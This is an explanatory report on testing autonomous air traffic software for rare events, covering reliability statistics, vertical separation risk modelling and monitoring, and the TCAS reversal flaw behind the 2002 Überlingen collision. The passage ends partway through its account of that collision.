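# Testing Autonomous Systems for Rare Corner Cases and Black Swan Events in Air Traffic Management

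## What rare events are and why testing rarely reaches them

Air traffic management is the set of services that keep aircraft apart and balance traffic with the capacity of airports and airspace. It extends from flight planning, long before departure, to controllers' instructions to pilots in the air. Computers have supported this work for decades, and a growing share of the software selects actions itself, which it either recommends to a human or carries out directly. Engineers call such software an autonomous system. Somebody has to show that it is safe before it enters service, but the events that matter most, above all collisions between airliners, almost never happen.

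Jet transport aircraft now fly more than 75 million hours a year, eight times as many as in 1970. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the present rate of mid-air collisions at about one per 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970. At that rate, the world's jet fleet would have one mid-air collision every eight or nine years. New software could make collisions several times more likely, and years might pass before the increase appeared in the accident record.

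### The layers that keep aircraft apart

Aviation relies on three layers of separation. The first, strategic separation, comes from airspace design and flight planning. For instance, eastbound aircraft fly at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. The second, tactical separation, is mostly the work of air traffic controllers, who watch the traffic and issue instructions. Near small airports without a control tower, pilots keep clear of each other by sight. The third is onboard collision avoidance equipment, which is most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

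Software is used in each layer, mostly to give advice. Since the 1970s, when transponders (the radio sets that answer a radar's signal) began to report altitude to the ground, computers have warned controllers when two flight paths are likely to conflict, and the controller decides what to do. On board, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and projects their flight paths forward. It issues a traffic alert and then, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Its successor, ACAS X, does the same job with a different decision method. With both systems, the pilot flies the manoeuvre.

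When both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system such as TCAS, the two systems already coordinate without the pilots. The system on the aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses its direction first and sends the other a message that rules out either climbing or descending. Even where the software only advises, the pilot has little time to question the advice, because TCAS is designed on the assumption that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds.

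Using several safety layers is attractive because small probabilities multiply. If three layers each failed independently once in a thousand demands, all three would fail together once in a billion. But their independence is doubtful. Controllers and TCAS both depend on the altitude that an aircraft's transponder reports, so one wrong altitude can mislead both. Safety engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent components at once.

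### Edge cases, corner cases and black swans

Engineers use several terms for rare events, and not always in the same sense. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defined edge cases and corner cases in its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Both definitions rely on the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Engineers describe this domain as a list of parameters, each with a range and a distribution. An edge case is a situation in which one of these parameters takes a rare value, such as a very strong wind. A corner case involves at least two parameters and, in EASA's wording, "occurs rarely on all of these parameters". An example is a very strong wind together with an aircraft type that seldom visits the airport.

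That second definition is narrow for air traffic. A late radio call, a crossing flight path and a busy controller are each ordinary, but all three at once may be rare and dangerous. EASA's wording would exclude this combination because no single parameter has a rare value. Koopman makes the same observation about self-driving cars in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. The software can recognise a pole, a pedestrian and a stop sign, but a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole may be about to turn it to "slow". A wider definition of corner case is therefore more useful here: a rare combination of two or more parameters, each of which may be ordinary alone.

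Koopman also defines rarity differently, counting as an edge case anything that the training data under-represents, however common it is in the world. This matters for a system trained on recorded traffic. Recordings made over a summer, for example, include little traffic in snow, and a tester who samples from the same recordings will miss those conditions too.

Both definitions assume that somebody has written down the right parameters. EASA has a separate term, "novelty", for a situation that lies inside the operational design domain as written, but would have fallen outside it if the designers had included a parameter they left out. Because the description of the domain is incomplete, drawing more samples from it will not reveal the problem.

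This comes close to what the essayist and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb called a black swan. The name recalls the Europeans who took all swans to be white until they saw the black ones of Australia. In Taleb's account, a black swan lies outside regular expectations and has an extreme impact, and people find explanations that make it look predictable only afterwards. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven tied the idea more closely to knowledge: a black swan is an extreme event that surprises the people responsible, given what they knew and believed. He distinguished three kinds:

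- events that nobody knew of;
- events that other people knew of, but the analysts did not;
- events that the analysts had listed and then set aside because they judged the probability negligible.

Aven's distinction is more practical for a tester because each kind of event calls for a different response. A tester cannot write a scenario for an event that nobody has imagined, but wide random variation in a simulation may produce it by chance, and spare capacity or a manual fallback may limit the harm. If other people already know of an event, the tester can learn about it from the incident reports of other countries and industries. If the analysts dismissed an event, the tester can simulate it right away to check whether they were right.

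A case from air traffic engineering shows how the categories overlap. *The Past is no Predictor of the Future* (Johnson, 2017), a talk at the Belgian air traffic provider Belgocontrol, describes a failure of a control centre's backup power. Batteries carry the load for the few seconds before a generator starts. Lightning sends surges through the national grid, the mains supply trips repeatedly, and each trip draws on the batteries before they have recharged. Eventually the power trips with no backup left. The design copes with a single surge, which is ordinary, but the sequence is a corner case in the wider sense. Whether it is also a black swan depends on the people in charge, since an engineer who had seen such a storm before would not be surprised. Johnson gives no date or place, so the case is best read as an illustration. It does not fully support his larger claim that such surprises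 mean the "death of risk assessment" in air traffic management, because an analyst who thought of repeated surges could calculate the battery drain quite easily.

### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

If the analysts have thought of everything and a test reproduces real operation perfectly, a simple calculation gives how much testing a claim about a rare failure requires.

Let a system go through n independent trials, each with the same unknown probability p of failure. The probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

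(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 trials without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%.

Aviation often works with failure rates of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. If each hour counts as a trial, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁹. The world's jets fly 75 million hours a year, so they would take 40 years to reach that total. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, or 63 years. A trial of 10,000 hours without a failure, which would be large for a new tool, shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 per hour, a bound 300,000 times too high.

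Even 40 years is optimistic, because a system with a true failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour would have only a one-in-twenty chance of completing 3 billion hours without failure. To have about a three-in-four chance, its failure rate would have to be ten times lower. The 40-year figure also assumes that neither the software nor the traffic changes during that time.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is reasonable when considered over the lifetime of a whole fleet. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate that if a critical aircraft system fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. An aircraft has many critical systems, so a probability of 0.1 for each is not very strict. Air traffic regulators reason similarly when they set a target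 level of safety, the highest accident rate they accept.

### The argument that testing cannot be enough

Two papers published in 1993 turned this arithmetic into a general argument about software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, begins by explaining why software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out and a program is either correct or incorrect. The program receives an unpredictable stream of inputs, some of which trigger a fault, so failures occur at random even though the faults have been there from the beginning.

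A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. One copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to fail for the first time. With ten thousand copies tested in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years. A test that stops at one failure gives a very poor estimate of the failure probability, so a serious test would last longer.

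Testers can try to shorten testing by extrapolating from the history of repairs. They find a bug, remove it, test again, and record how long each new version runs before it fails. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this record and uses it to predict the reliability of the final version. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as testers removed six bugs. The required level, for a system that takes ten inputs a second, was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. According to the fitted curve, the program would reach that level once testers had removed 23 bugs, but the last bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take 340,000 years.

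In Butler and Finelli's calculation, the testing time depends on the number of decisions a system makes rather than the number of hours it runs. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a system that decides ten times a second needs over a million years of testing, one that decides once an hour needs about 32 years, and one that decides once a day needs 16 months. A tool that proposes a traffic plan each morning therefore looks far more testable than one that steers aircraft, but they warn against relying on this. Slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and somebody has to establish whether each answer was right, which is hard for a traffic plan with thousands of flights.

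Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from debugging records. They compared the total test time for a command and control system with its estimated mean time to the next failure. Total test time was 22 times that estimate after 40 failures and 70 times after 130. The faults that cause failures most frequently are often found early, so each later repair takes more testing and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how serious it might be.

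They also argued that software does not behave continuously, as a steel beam does. An engineer who loads a beam with twice the expected weight learns something about how it handles all smaller weights. A program can handle one input correctly and fail on a nearly identical one, and the failure is triggered by a particular combination of events rather than an excess of any one stress. A tester therefore learns less when a program passes a severe test than when a beam does.

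Butler and Finelli also reject the idea that designers could build the system out of several programs, written by separate teams, and multiply their failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming independence at the level of 10⁻⁹ would need as much testing as the original claim. The same objection applies to the three layers of separation, because people can observe each layer failing on its own but have very few observations of all the layers failing together.

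### What prior evidence can add

The 1993 conclusion was about testing alone. An assessor usually also knows how the developers worked, whether a mathematical proof covers part of the program, and how similar systems have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini accepted even then that combining such evidence supports stronger claims, though they thought it would still fall short, often by several orders of magnitude. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) held to that message but denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. The limit varies with the system and the evidence.

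They also put new weight on the "probability of perfection", the probability that a program has no dangerous faults at all. A proof or a very careful development process helps assessors estimate this probability, but it gives them little help in judging whether a program fails once in 10⁶ hours or once in 10⁸. Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives, can use this estimate. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend, and assumes the worst about everything else.

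A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose the assessor believes, with probability q, that the software has no dangerous fault. The worst assumption about the remaining probability is that the failure rate is just above 10⁻⁹, since that is the unacceptable rate that testing detects least easily. After t hours without failure, the probability that the software is unacceptable is

(1 − q)e^(−λt) / [q + (1 − q)e^(−λt)], with λ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

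An assessor who starts at q = 0.5 needs about 2.9 billion hours of testing to bring this down to 5%, nearly the same as under the rule of three. Starting at q = 0.9 reduces the requirement to about 750 million hours, or ten years of the world's jet traffic. At q = 0.95, the assessor needs no testing.

The reply is correct, but somebody then has to justify the prior of 0.9. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that there was hardly any evidence for doing so, because nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, and users of IEC 61508, the main industrial safety standard, could not agree on what compliance implied about reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but elsewhere acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high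 reliability that way.

Littlewood and Strigini reasonably argue that assessing design faults involves probabilities, because a dispute about which practice leads to fewer accidents is a dispute about probabilities. They reject the view of some engineers that probabilities have no place in this assessment, and the view of others that, because proof is infeasible, systems should be certified by good practice with no number attached. In 1993 they advised either not deploying the system, deploying it with openly limited confidence, or accepting a less demanding requirement at first and treating that as a political decision about risk.

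### Why simulation does not remove the problem

Simulation makes it practical to test a system for many hours without risking lives. The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, draws random situations from a model of the traffic, runs the system in each and counts the failures. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure probability as the average of a quantity that equals 1 when a run ends in failure and 0 when it does not.

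The cost follows from the statistics of such an average. With n runs and a true failure probability p, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is about

1/√(np).

The expected number of failures in the sample is np, so an accuracy of 10% requires about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁹, this means 10¹¹ runs. One processor would take a little over three years if each run took a millisecond, and more than 3,000 years if each took a second. The developers will also want to repeat the runs whenever they change the software. Rare-event simulation can greatly reduce the number of runs by steering the samples towards failures and then correcting the estimate for that bias.

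Faster computers do not correct errors in the model. If the simulated pilots respond more promptly than real ones, then 10¹¹ runs yield a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had shifted the doubt from the length of the test to whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the program that marks each run as a success or a failure is correct. On collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues note that simulation covers far more situations than flight tests can, but that flight tests remain essential because simulation may leave out some of the complexity of real operations.

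### Why coverage worsens with scale

The number of situations to test grows much faster than the system. Ten parameters with ten possible values each give 10¹⁰ combinations, and an eleventh parameter multiplies the total by ten. Corso and colleagues point out that a failure is usually a sequence of events, so the tester also has to search through whole histories. Five possible disturbances at each of 20 steps give almost 10¹⁴ histories.

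The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the traffic itself. In a group of n aircraft, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a possible conflict: 10 aircraft form 45 pairs, 20 form 190, and 100 form 4,950. Doubling the traffic in a given airspace therefore roughly quadruples the pairs, although most are far apart and harmless. Counting pairs also leaves out encounters between three aircraft, where an instruction that separates two of them may push one towards the third. Twenty aircraft form 1,140 groups of three. Three-aircraft encounters are rare in practice, and designers often simplify them. ACAS X evaluates each nearby aircraft in isolation and then picks the manoeuvre with the best worst-case result. The models that generate test encounters for collision avoidance likewise produce mainly pairs. These simplifications keep the work manageable, but they cover three-aircraft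 corner cases less thoroughly.

Wider use also exposes a system to more rare events. Koopman describes the rare events of road traffic as a "heavy tail" of a huge number of different events, each so unlikely that the training data probably lacks it, which together pose a risk too large to ignore. Air traffic follows stricter rules than road traffic, so its tail may well be thinner, but the same arithmetic applies. A thousand distinct hazards, each with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, would have a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. There would be about a 90% chance that none of them occurred in a trial of a million hours. Worldwide jet traffic would have seven or eight such events a year, nearly always from different hazards, and fixing any one hazard would lower the combined rate by only 0.1%.

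## Reduced vertical separation: setting and checking a collision risk target

When regulators decided to halve the vertical distance between cruising airliners, they had to show that the change would cause almost no collisions. Collisions were too rare for them to show this by counting.

Pilots cruise at flight levels, which are pressure altimeter readings in hundreds of feet, so flight level 290 is roughly 29,000 feet. Pressure altimeters become less accurate in thin air, so in 1960 aviation authorities doubled the minimum vertical spacing above flight level 290 from 1,000 to 2,000 feet. Returning to 1,000 feet between flight levels 290 and 410 would provide 13 levels instead of seven and let more aircraft fly where they burn the least fuel. According to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO),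 the United Nations agency for civil aviation, early attempts to decide whether to return to 1,000 feet failed mainly because nobody had a clear way to assess the risk.

Rising fuel prices in the 1970s revived the idea. Eight states began studies in 1982, and in December 1988 an ICAO panel concluded that a separation of 1,000 feet was technically feasible. Airlines first flew with the reduced spacing over the North Atlantic on 27 March 1997, and by 2012 it applied worldwide. The relevant equipment was each aircraft's altimeters and its automatic altitude-keeping device, which holds the aircraft at its level.

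### Reich's collision risk model

The panel used a model that P. G. Reich developed in the 1960s at Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment. Reich treated each aircraft as a box. Two aircraft collide when their boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. For aircraft on the same route at neighbouring levels, the vertical form of the model is approximately

R = F × L × V

where

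- R is the number of fatal accidents per flight hour from loss of vertical separation;
- F is the passing frequency, the number of times per flight hour that an aircraft passes another on the next level;
- L is the probability that the two aircraft overlap sideways as they pass;
- V is the probability that they overlap vertically, although their assigned levels are 1,000 feet apart.

Suppose an aircraft meets oncoming traffic on the next level twice an hour, with L = 0.05 and V = 10⁻⁸. Then F × L = 0.1, so the aircraft passes directly above or below another once every ten hours. Multiplying by V gives 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour. A collision counts as two accidents because it destroys two aircraft, so this rate equals one collision per two billion flight hours.

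The full model also allows for the speed at which the aircraft drift towards each other. With ICAO's values, this correction adds only about 4% for head-on traffic. It matters more when one aircraft slowly overtakes another, because they stay close for longer. One overtaking pass counts the same as 2.6 head-on passes.

Better navigation can increase the collision risk, because aircraft that follow the centre of a route precisely are more likely to hit each other if their vertical separation fails. ICAO calculates the sideways factor, L, as w/(s√2), where w is the aircraft's width and s is the standard deviation of its sideways error. A width of 45 metres and a standard deviation of 550 metres give L = 0.058. If better navigation halves the deviation to 275 metres, L doubles to 0.116, and so does the collision risk. An estimate from the 1980s could therefore become too low because navigation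 improved.

### How regulators chose the target

The model estimates the risk, but people have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Most of the states in the study started from worldwide accident records, projected them forward to about the year 2000 with an allowance for improving safety, and assigned part of the total to vertical collisions. Some also calculated the average time between collisions that a target implied, and adjusted the target until that time seemed acceptable. The resulting targets ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour. The panel agreed on 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

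This target level of safety covered only technical risk, meaning the risk of collisions caused by errors in altimeters and altitude-keeping equipment. Planners preparing to introduce the new spacing in the North Atlantic added a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ for loss of vertical separation from any cause, and other regions adopted the same figure. It allows one collision per 400 million flight hours, which is somewhat more frequent than the current mid-air collision rate of one per 650 million given by Katz and colleagues.

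By the rule of three, demonstrating the technical target from accident records alone would take 1.2 billion flight hours without an accident. The panel instead used the model to calculate the largest V that would meet the target. It assumed 2.5 head-on passes per flight hour, which left room for traffic growth, and took L as 0.058. Dividing 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ by the product of these two figures, 0.145, gives a maximum V of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. This calculation turned the limit on collisions into a limit on height errors, which engineers can measure on ordinary flights.

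### How monitoring stations measure altimeter error

Controllers see only the altitude that an aircraft's own altimeter sends through its transponder, so monitoring programmes measure height independently. Some use GPS units on board, while Europe has ground stations at Nattenheim, Geneva and Linz that use transponder signals. *Developments in Aircraft RVSM Height Monitoring in Europe* (Lewis, 2025) puts the stations' operating cost at less than one euro per result.

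The station tracks the aircraft's height for at least 30 seconds of level flight. Analysts use weather data to calculate the true height of the assigned flight level at that place and time, since a flight level is a surface of equal pressure that rises and falls with the weather. The difference between the two heights is the total vertical error. Subtracting the deviation that the transponder reports leaves the altimetry system error.

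For example, suppose flight level 350 lies at a true height of 35,600 feet one day, and a station measures an aircraft assigned to it at 35,780 feet. The transponder reports exactly 35,000 feet, so the controller sees nothing wrong, but the aircraft is 180 feet too high and the whole error comes from the altimetry. Monitoring agencies would flag it, since ICAO's manual gives 160 feet as a typical threshold for attention, although the error is within the 245-foot limit for compliance.

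An aircraft's altimetry error tends to stay about the same from flight to flight until damage or repair changes it. Repeated readings from one aircraft provide little information about the rest of the fleet, so the agencies try to measure as many individual aircraft as they can. Before relying on the new spacing over the North Atlantic, they measured about 80% of the aircraft they expected to use it. The agencies for North America and the Pacific identified 278 aircraft with large altimetry errors between 2016 and 2026, according to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), which covers a regional safety monitoring group for Asia and the Pacific.

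### How the tail of the distribution changes the answer

Even with good measurements, a V of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ is too small to observe directly. Confirming it would take about 180 million independent pairs of aircraft with no overlap, and *The Probability of Overlap in the Vertical Dimension* (2009) describes vertical error data as expensive and slow to collect. Analysts instead fit a curve to the errors they have measured and extend it to errors they have never seen. They then combine the curve with itself, because an overlap usually involves errors in both aircraft, with the upper one too low and the lower one too high by a total of about 1,000 feet.

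The choice of curve greatly affects the result. ICAO requires that fewer than 2 in 1,000 errors exceed 300 feet. The table compares two common curves that match this figure exactly, the normal distribution and the double exponential distribution, whose tail falls away more slowly. The calculation assumes that each aircraft is 50 feet tall and that the errors of the two aircraft are independent.

| Quantity | Normal | Double exponential | ICAO's limit |
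|---|---|---|---|
| Errors beyond 300 ft | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Errors beyond 500 ft | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Errors beyond 650 ft | 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Vertical overlap of a pair (V) | 2.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The two curves give the same proportion of errors beyond 300 feet, but their estimates of V differ by a factor of nearly 6,000. The risk looks negligible with the normal curve but comes close to the limit with the double exponential.

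More data can help distinguish the two curves. In 100,000 independent measurements, the double exponential predicts about three errors beyond 500 feet, while under the normal curve there would almost certainly be none. ICAO's separate limits at 500 and 650 feet serve this purpose, and the double exponential in the table would fail both. But a smooth curve of either kind may miss a few aircraft with an unusual fault, which is another reason to measure individual aircraft. Analysts can also fit a separate curve to each aircraft type and weight it by how often that type flies in the airspace. ICAO considers this method more accurate when the sample does not match the traffic, though it leaves fewer measurements for each curve.

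### Why operational errors can outweigh technical ones

An altimeter error of 1,000 feet is extremely rare, but a pilot who mishears "flight level 350" as "flight level 360" makes an error of the same size. The altimeter and autopilot then work correctly, and the aircraft stays at a level where other traffic may be flying.

Handovers between control centres can have the same effect. For example, one centre tells the next that a flight will arrive at level 350. The flight then climbs to 370, but nobody passes on the change. The receiving controller believes level 370 is free and may assign it to another aircraft. RASG-PA, the aviation safety group for the Americas, attributes more than 75% of large height deviations at the boundaries between control regions to such coordination errors. A large height deviation is a departure of 300 feet or more from the level the controller assigned or expected.

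To estimate the risk, analysts multiply the share of flying time that aircraft spend at wrong levels by the probability that two aircraft at the same nominal level overlap vertically. The result replaces V in Reich's model. In 2025, deviations in Pacific and Japanese airspace lasted 383 minutes in total out of 3.8 million flight hours, or about one part in 600,000, yet operational errors accounted for 96% of the estimated vertical collision risk.

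ICAO does not expect the reduced spacing to make such errors more frequent, because pilots and controllers make them whatever the spacing. But the consequences can change, because an aircraft that descends in an emergency crosses twice as many levels as before, any of which may have traffic.

### Estimates for 2025

The monitoring agencies in Asia and the Pacific calculate technical and operational risk every year. The table gives their estimates for 2025 in units of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, in which the overall target is 5.0. The last column gives the number of deviation reports, both vertical and horizontal.

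| Airspace | Technical | Operational | Total | Flight hours per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 | 7,823 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 | 19,067 |
| Australia and south-west Pacific | 0.10 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 11,013 |
| Indonesia | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 | 4,349 |
| Southeast Asia | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 | 46,259 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 | 36,979 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 9,336 |

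Every area met the technical target, but risk in the Pacific was about 60% above the overall target. It was also above that target in 2024, when PARMO, the agency that monitors the area, counted 880.5 minutes flown at incorrect levels.

When the estimated risk exceeds the target, regional authorities have to find the causes and act on them, but the 2,000-foot spacing does not automatically return. After one aircraft in the Pacific spent 64 minutes in a height deviation in 2025, engineers changed the air traffic control software and controllers received refresher training. On the busy routes between Hawaii and the North American mainland, 37 of 42 deviations involved late or missing updates to handover information. Controllers there now have an advisory tool that warns of conflicts that wrong handover information may cause, but they must start each check by hand. The number of deviations on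 these routes barely changed, from 40 in 2024 to 42 in 2025, but their total duration fell by half. The estimated risk fell from 15.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 6.4 × 10⁻⁹, still above the target. Honolulu's control centre plans to bring a new automation system into full use in 2027.

These estimates are less precise than they look. Japan's rose from 2.36 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.91 × 10⁻⁹ in the assessment for 2024. JASMA, the Japanese monitoring agency, reported the new figure as below the target, but a 2% margin means little when the estimate can double from one assessment to the next. Incident reports also rarely include how long an aircraft spent at a wrong level, so analysts often have to use a cautious guess.

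Reporting habits also affect the results. In the Australian group of regions, reports of large height deviations rose from 71 to 123 in a year, and the estimated risk more than doubled. These figures alone are not enough to tell whether flying became more dangerous or people reported more. Southeast Asia and South Asia have the fewest reports per flight hour in the table, and they are the only areas where technical risk exceeds operational risk. Their monitoring agency noted that Delhi, Hanoi and several other regions repeatedly filed monthly returns of zero deviations, and raised the possibility of under-reporting. North Korea's airspace had 319 flight hours and no reports, so its estimated risk was exactly zero.

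### Errors outside the model

A missing report lowers the estimate for a known type of error, but omitting a type leaves its risk out of the estimate entirely. For example, the 1988 calculation covered only collisions caused by height-keeping errors after controllers had separated the aircraft correctly. It left out turbulence, emergency descents, reactions to collision avoidance alerts and mistaken instructions. Planners knew of these dangers, which were later included in the assessment under the overall target.

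More recently, in July 2025, the Asia-Pacific monitoring group adopted a separate category for deviations caused by jamming and false signals in satellite navigation (ICAO, 2025). At a meeting in June 2026, the European and North Atlantic agencies warned that such interference also affects the monitoring of altimetry errors. The same interference can therefore disturb both an aircraft and the measurements meant to reveal the disturbance. At that meeting, the world's monitoring agencies could not agree on how to calculate the risk from aircraft that fly in this airspace without approval, or on whether to classify that risk as technical or operational.

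The calculation of V also assumes that the two aircraft's height errors are independent. Strong waves in the air over mountains, which ICAO singles out as particularly harmful to height-keeping, could disturb both aircraft at once. Such dependence would matter more if regulators reduced the spacing again. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry*, a study from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR, found that aircraft with satellite-based altimetry could theoretically meet the target at 500 feet, but only by a small margin. False satellite signals might then give neighbouring aircraft wrong heights at the same time, and combining two independent error curves would not capture that risk.

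## The TCAS reversal flaw and the Überlingen collision

TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry, is the last defence when a pilot's or controller's mistake puts two aircraft on a collision course. In early 2000, analysts in Europe found that its newest version could fail if one of the two crews flew against its advice. Two years later, 71 people died in the Überlingen collision, which followed this pattern.

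### How TCAS II chooses an advisory

TCAS II projects both flight paths in straight lines to find when the aircraft will be closest. Above flight level 200, the traffic alert comes about 48 seconds before the closest point and the resolution advisory about 35 seconds before, according to the *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) of the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

TCAS selects an advisory in two steps. It first compares a standard climb with a standard descent and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation at the closest point of approach. It then picks the weakest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the required separation is 400 feet. Stopping the climb would give too little, while descents at 1,500 and 2,500 feet per minute would both give enough, so TCAS advises the slower descent.

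Each projection assumes that the pilot waits five seconds and then accelerates steadily, normally at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A pilot who starts from level flight 35 seconds before the closest point and responds this way climbs or descends about 710 feet. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, they pass about 1,400 feet apart. If both descend in the same way, their manoeuvres add no separation.

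The benefit of TCAS therefore depends heavily on what the pilots do. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which it cuts the risk of mid-air collision about 8-fold if one aircraft carries it, and about 62-fold if both carry it and both crews follow their advisories.

### How the reversal logic could fail

Sometimes the first advisory turns out to be wrong, and TCAS can then reverse it, for example from "climb" to "descend". The older version 6.04a did this only against aircraft without TCAS. Version 7.0 extended reversals to encounters between two equipped aircraft, mainly for cases in which one pilot did not comply. But three of its rules could block or delay the reversal:

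- Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start one.
- That aircraft kept its advisory as long as the projected manoeuvre would resolve the conflict. The projection assumed that its own crew would comply, even while they were doing the opposite.
- The logic did not allow a reversal while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

Suppose two aircraft converge at the same level. TCAS advises crew A to climb and crew B to descend, but a controller has just told crew A to descend, and they obey the controller. Both aircraft descend at similar rates and stay within 100 feet of each other. If aircraft A has the lower address, its TCAS keeps projecting a climb even though the crew is descending. The 100-foot rule can still prevent a reversal if aircraft B has the lower address. A late instruction, a pilot who trusts the controller and similar descent rates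 are each ordinary, so this is a corner case in the wider sense.

The usual tests were poorly suited to finding the reversal flaw because a simulation in which every pilot complies cannot show what happens when one does not. In *SIR Final Report*, a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, Chabert (2004) notes that the designers built the TCAS logic around the standard pilot response and that most estimates of its benefit assumed the same response.

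### Warnings before the collision

A EUROCONTROL project identified the flaw in early 2000 by simulating late instructions from controllers. Analysts had seen a related failure in 1995, when they simulated encounters between an aircraft using TCAS version 6.04a and one that received no advisories. In mid-2000, the project ran simulations on about 600,000 flight hours of French radar recordings. It estimated that an encounter leading to a reversal would occur every two months in French airspace, a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. Chabert reports that the analysts did not consider such encounters rare.

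A real case soon followed in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a guide for pilots, lists the reversal flaw as a contributing factor. In *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (2006), Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar judge that a reversal might have prevented the near collision.

In Belgium that July, a crew cleared to flight level 270 climbed past it towards another aircraft at level 280. TCAS advised the crew to climb, but they descended, while the other crew followed an advisory to descend. In a simulation of the encounter with version 7.0, the reversal came one second before the closest point, too late to help. The aircraft passed 108 feet apart vertically. Through its monitoring, EUROCONTROL found three more cases in France and Germany between November 2001 and March 2002.

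In mid-2002, analysts used these reports to make a new estimate. One large European airline had experienced two such events in about 423,000 flight hours, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Zeitlin and colleagues put the probability that an event would end in a collision at 0.0046. With 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, this gives about one collision every four years, a higher rate than ICAO's target level of safety allows.

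However, two events are very little evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the event rate runs from 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. With the same probability of collision, the collision rate could be anywhere from one a year to one every 30 years.

### The collision on 1 July 2002

A Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board, and a Boeing 757 freighter was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Late in the evening they converged at flight level 360 near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, in airspace controlled from Zurich. The only controller on duty in the control room was also handling a delayed Airbus on another frequency, and had to move between two workstations to speak on both.

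At 21:34:49 UTC, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to flight level 350. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the control column forward. A copilot with no official function on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot briefly pulled back, and the descent stopped steepening. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again.

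The controller also reported traffic at the crew's two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when the Boeing was on their left. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and reported the descent at 21:35:19, but the controller did not hear them.

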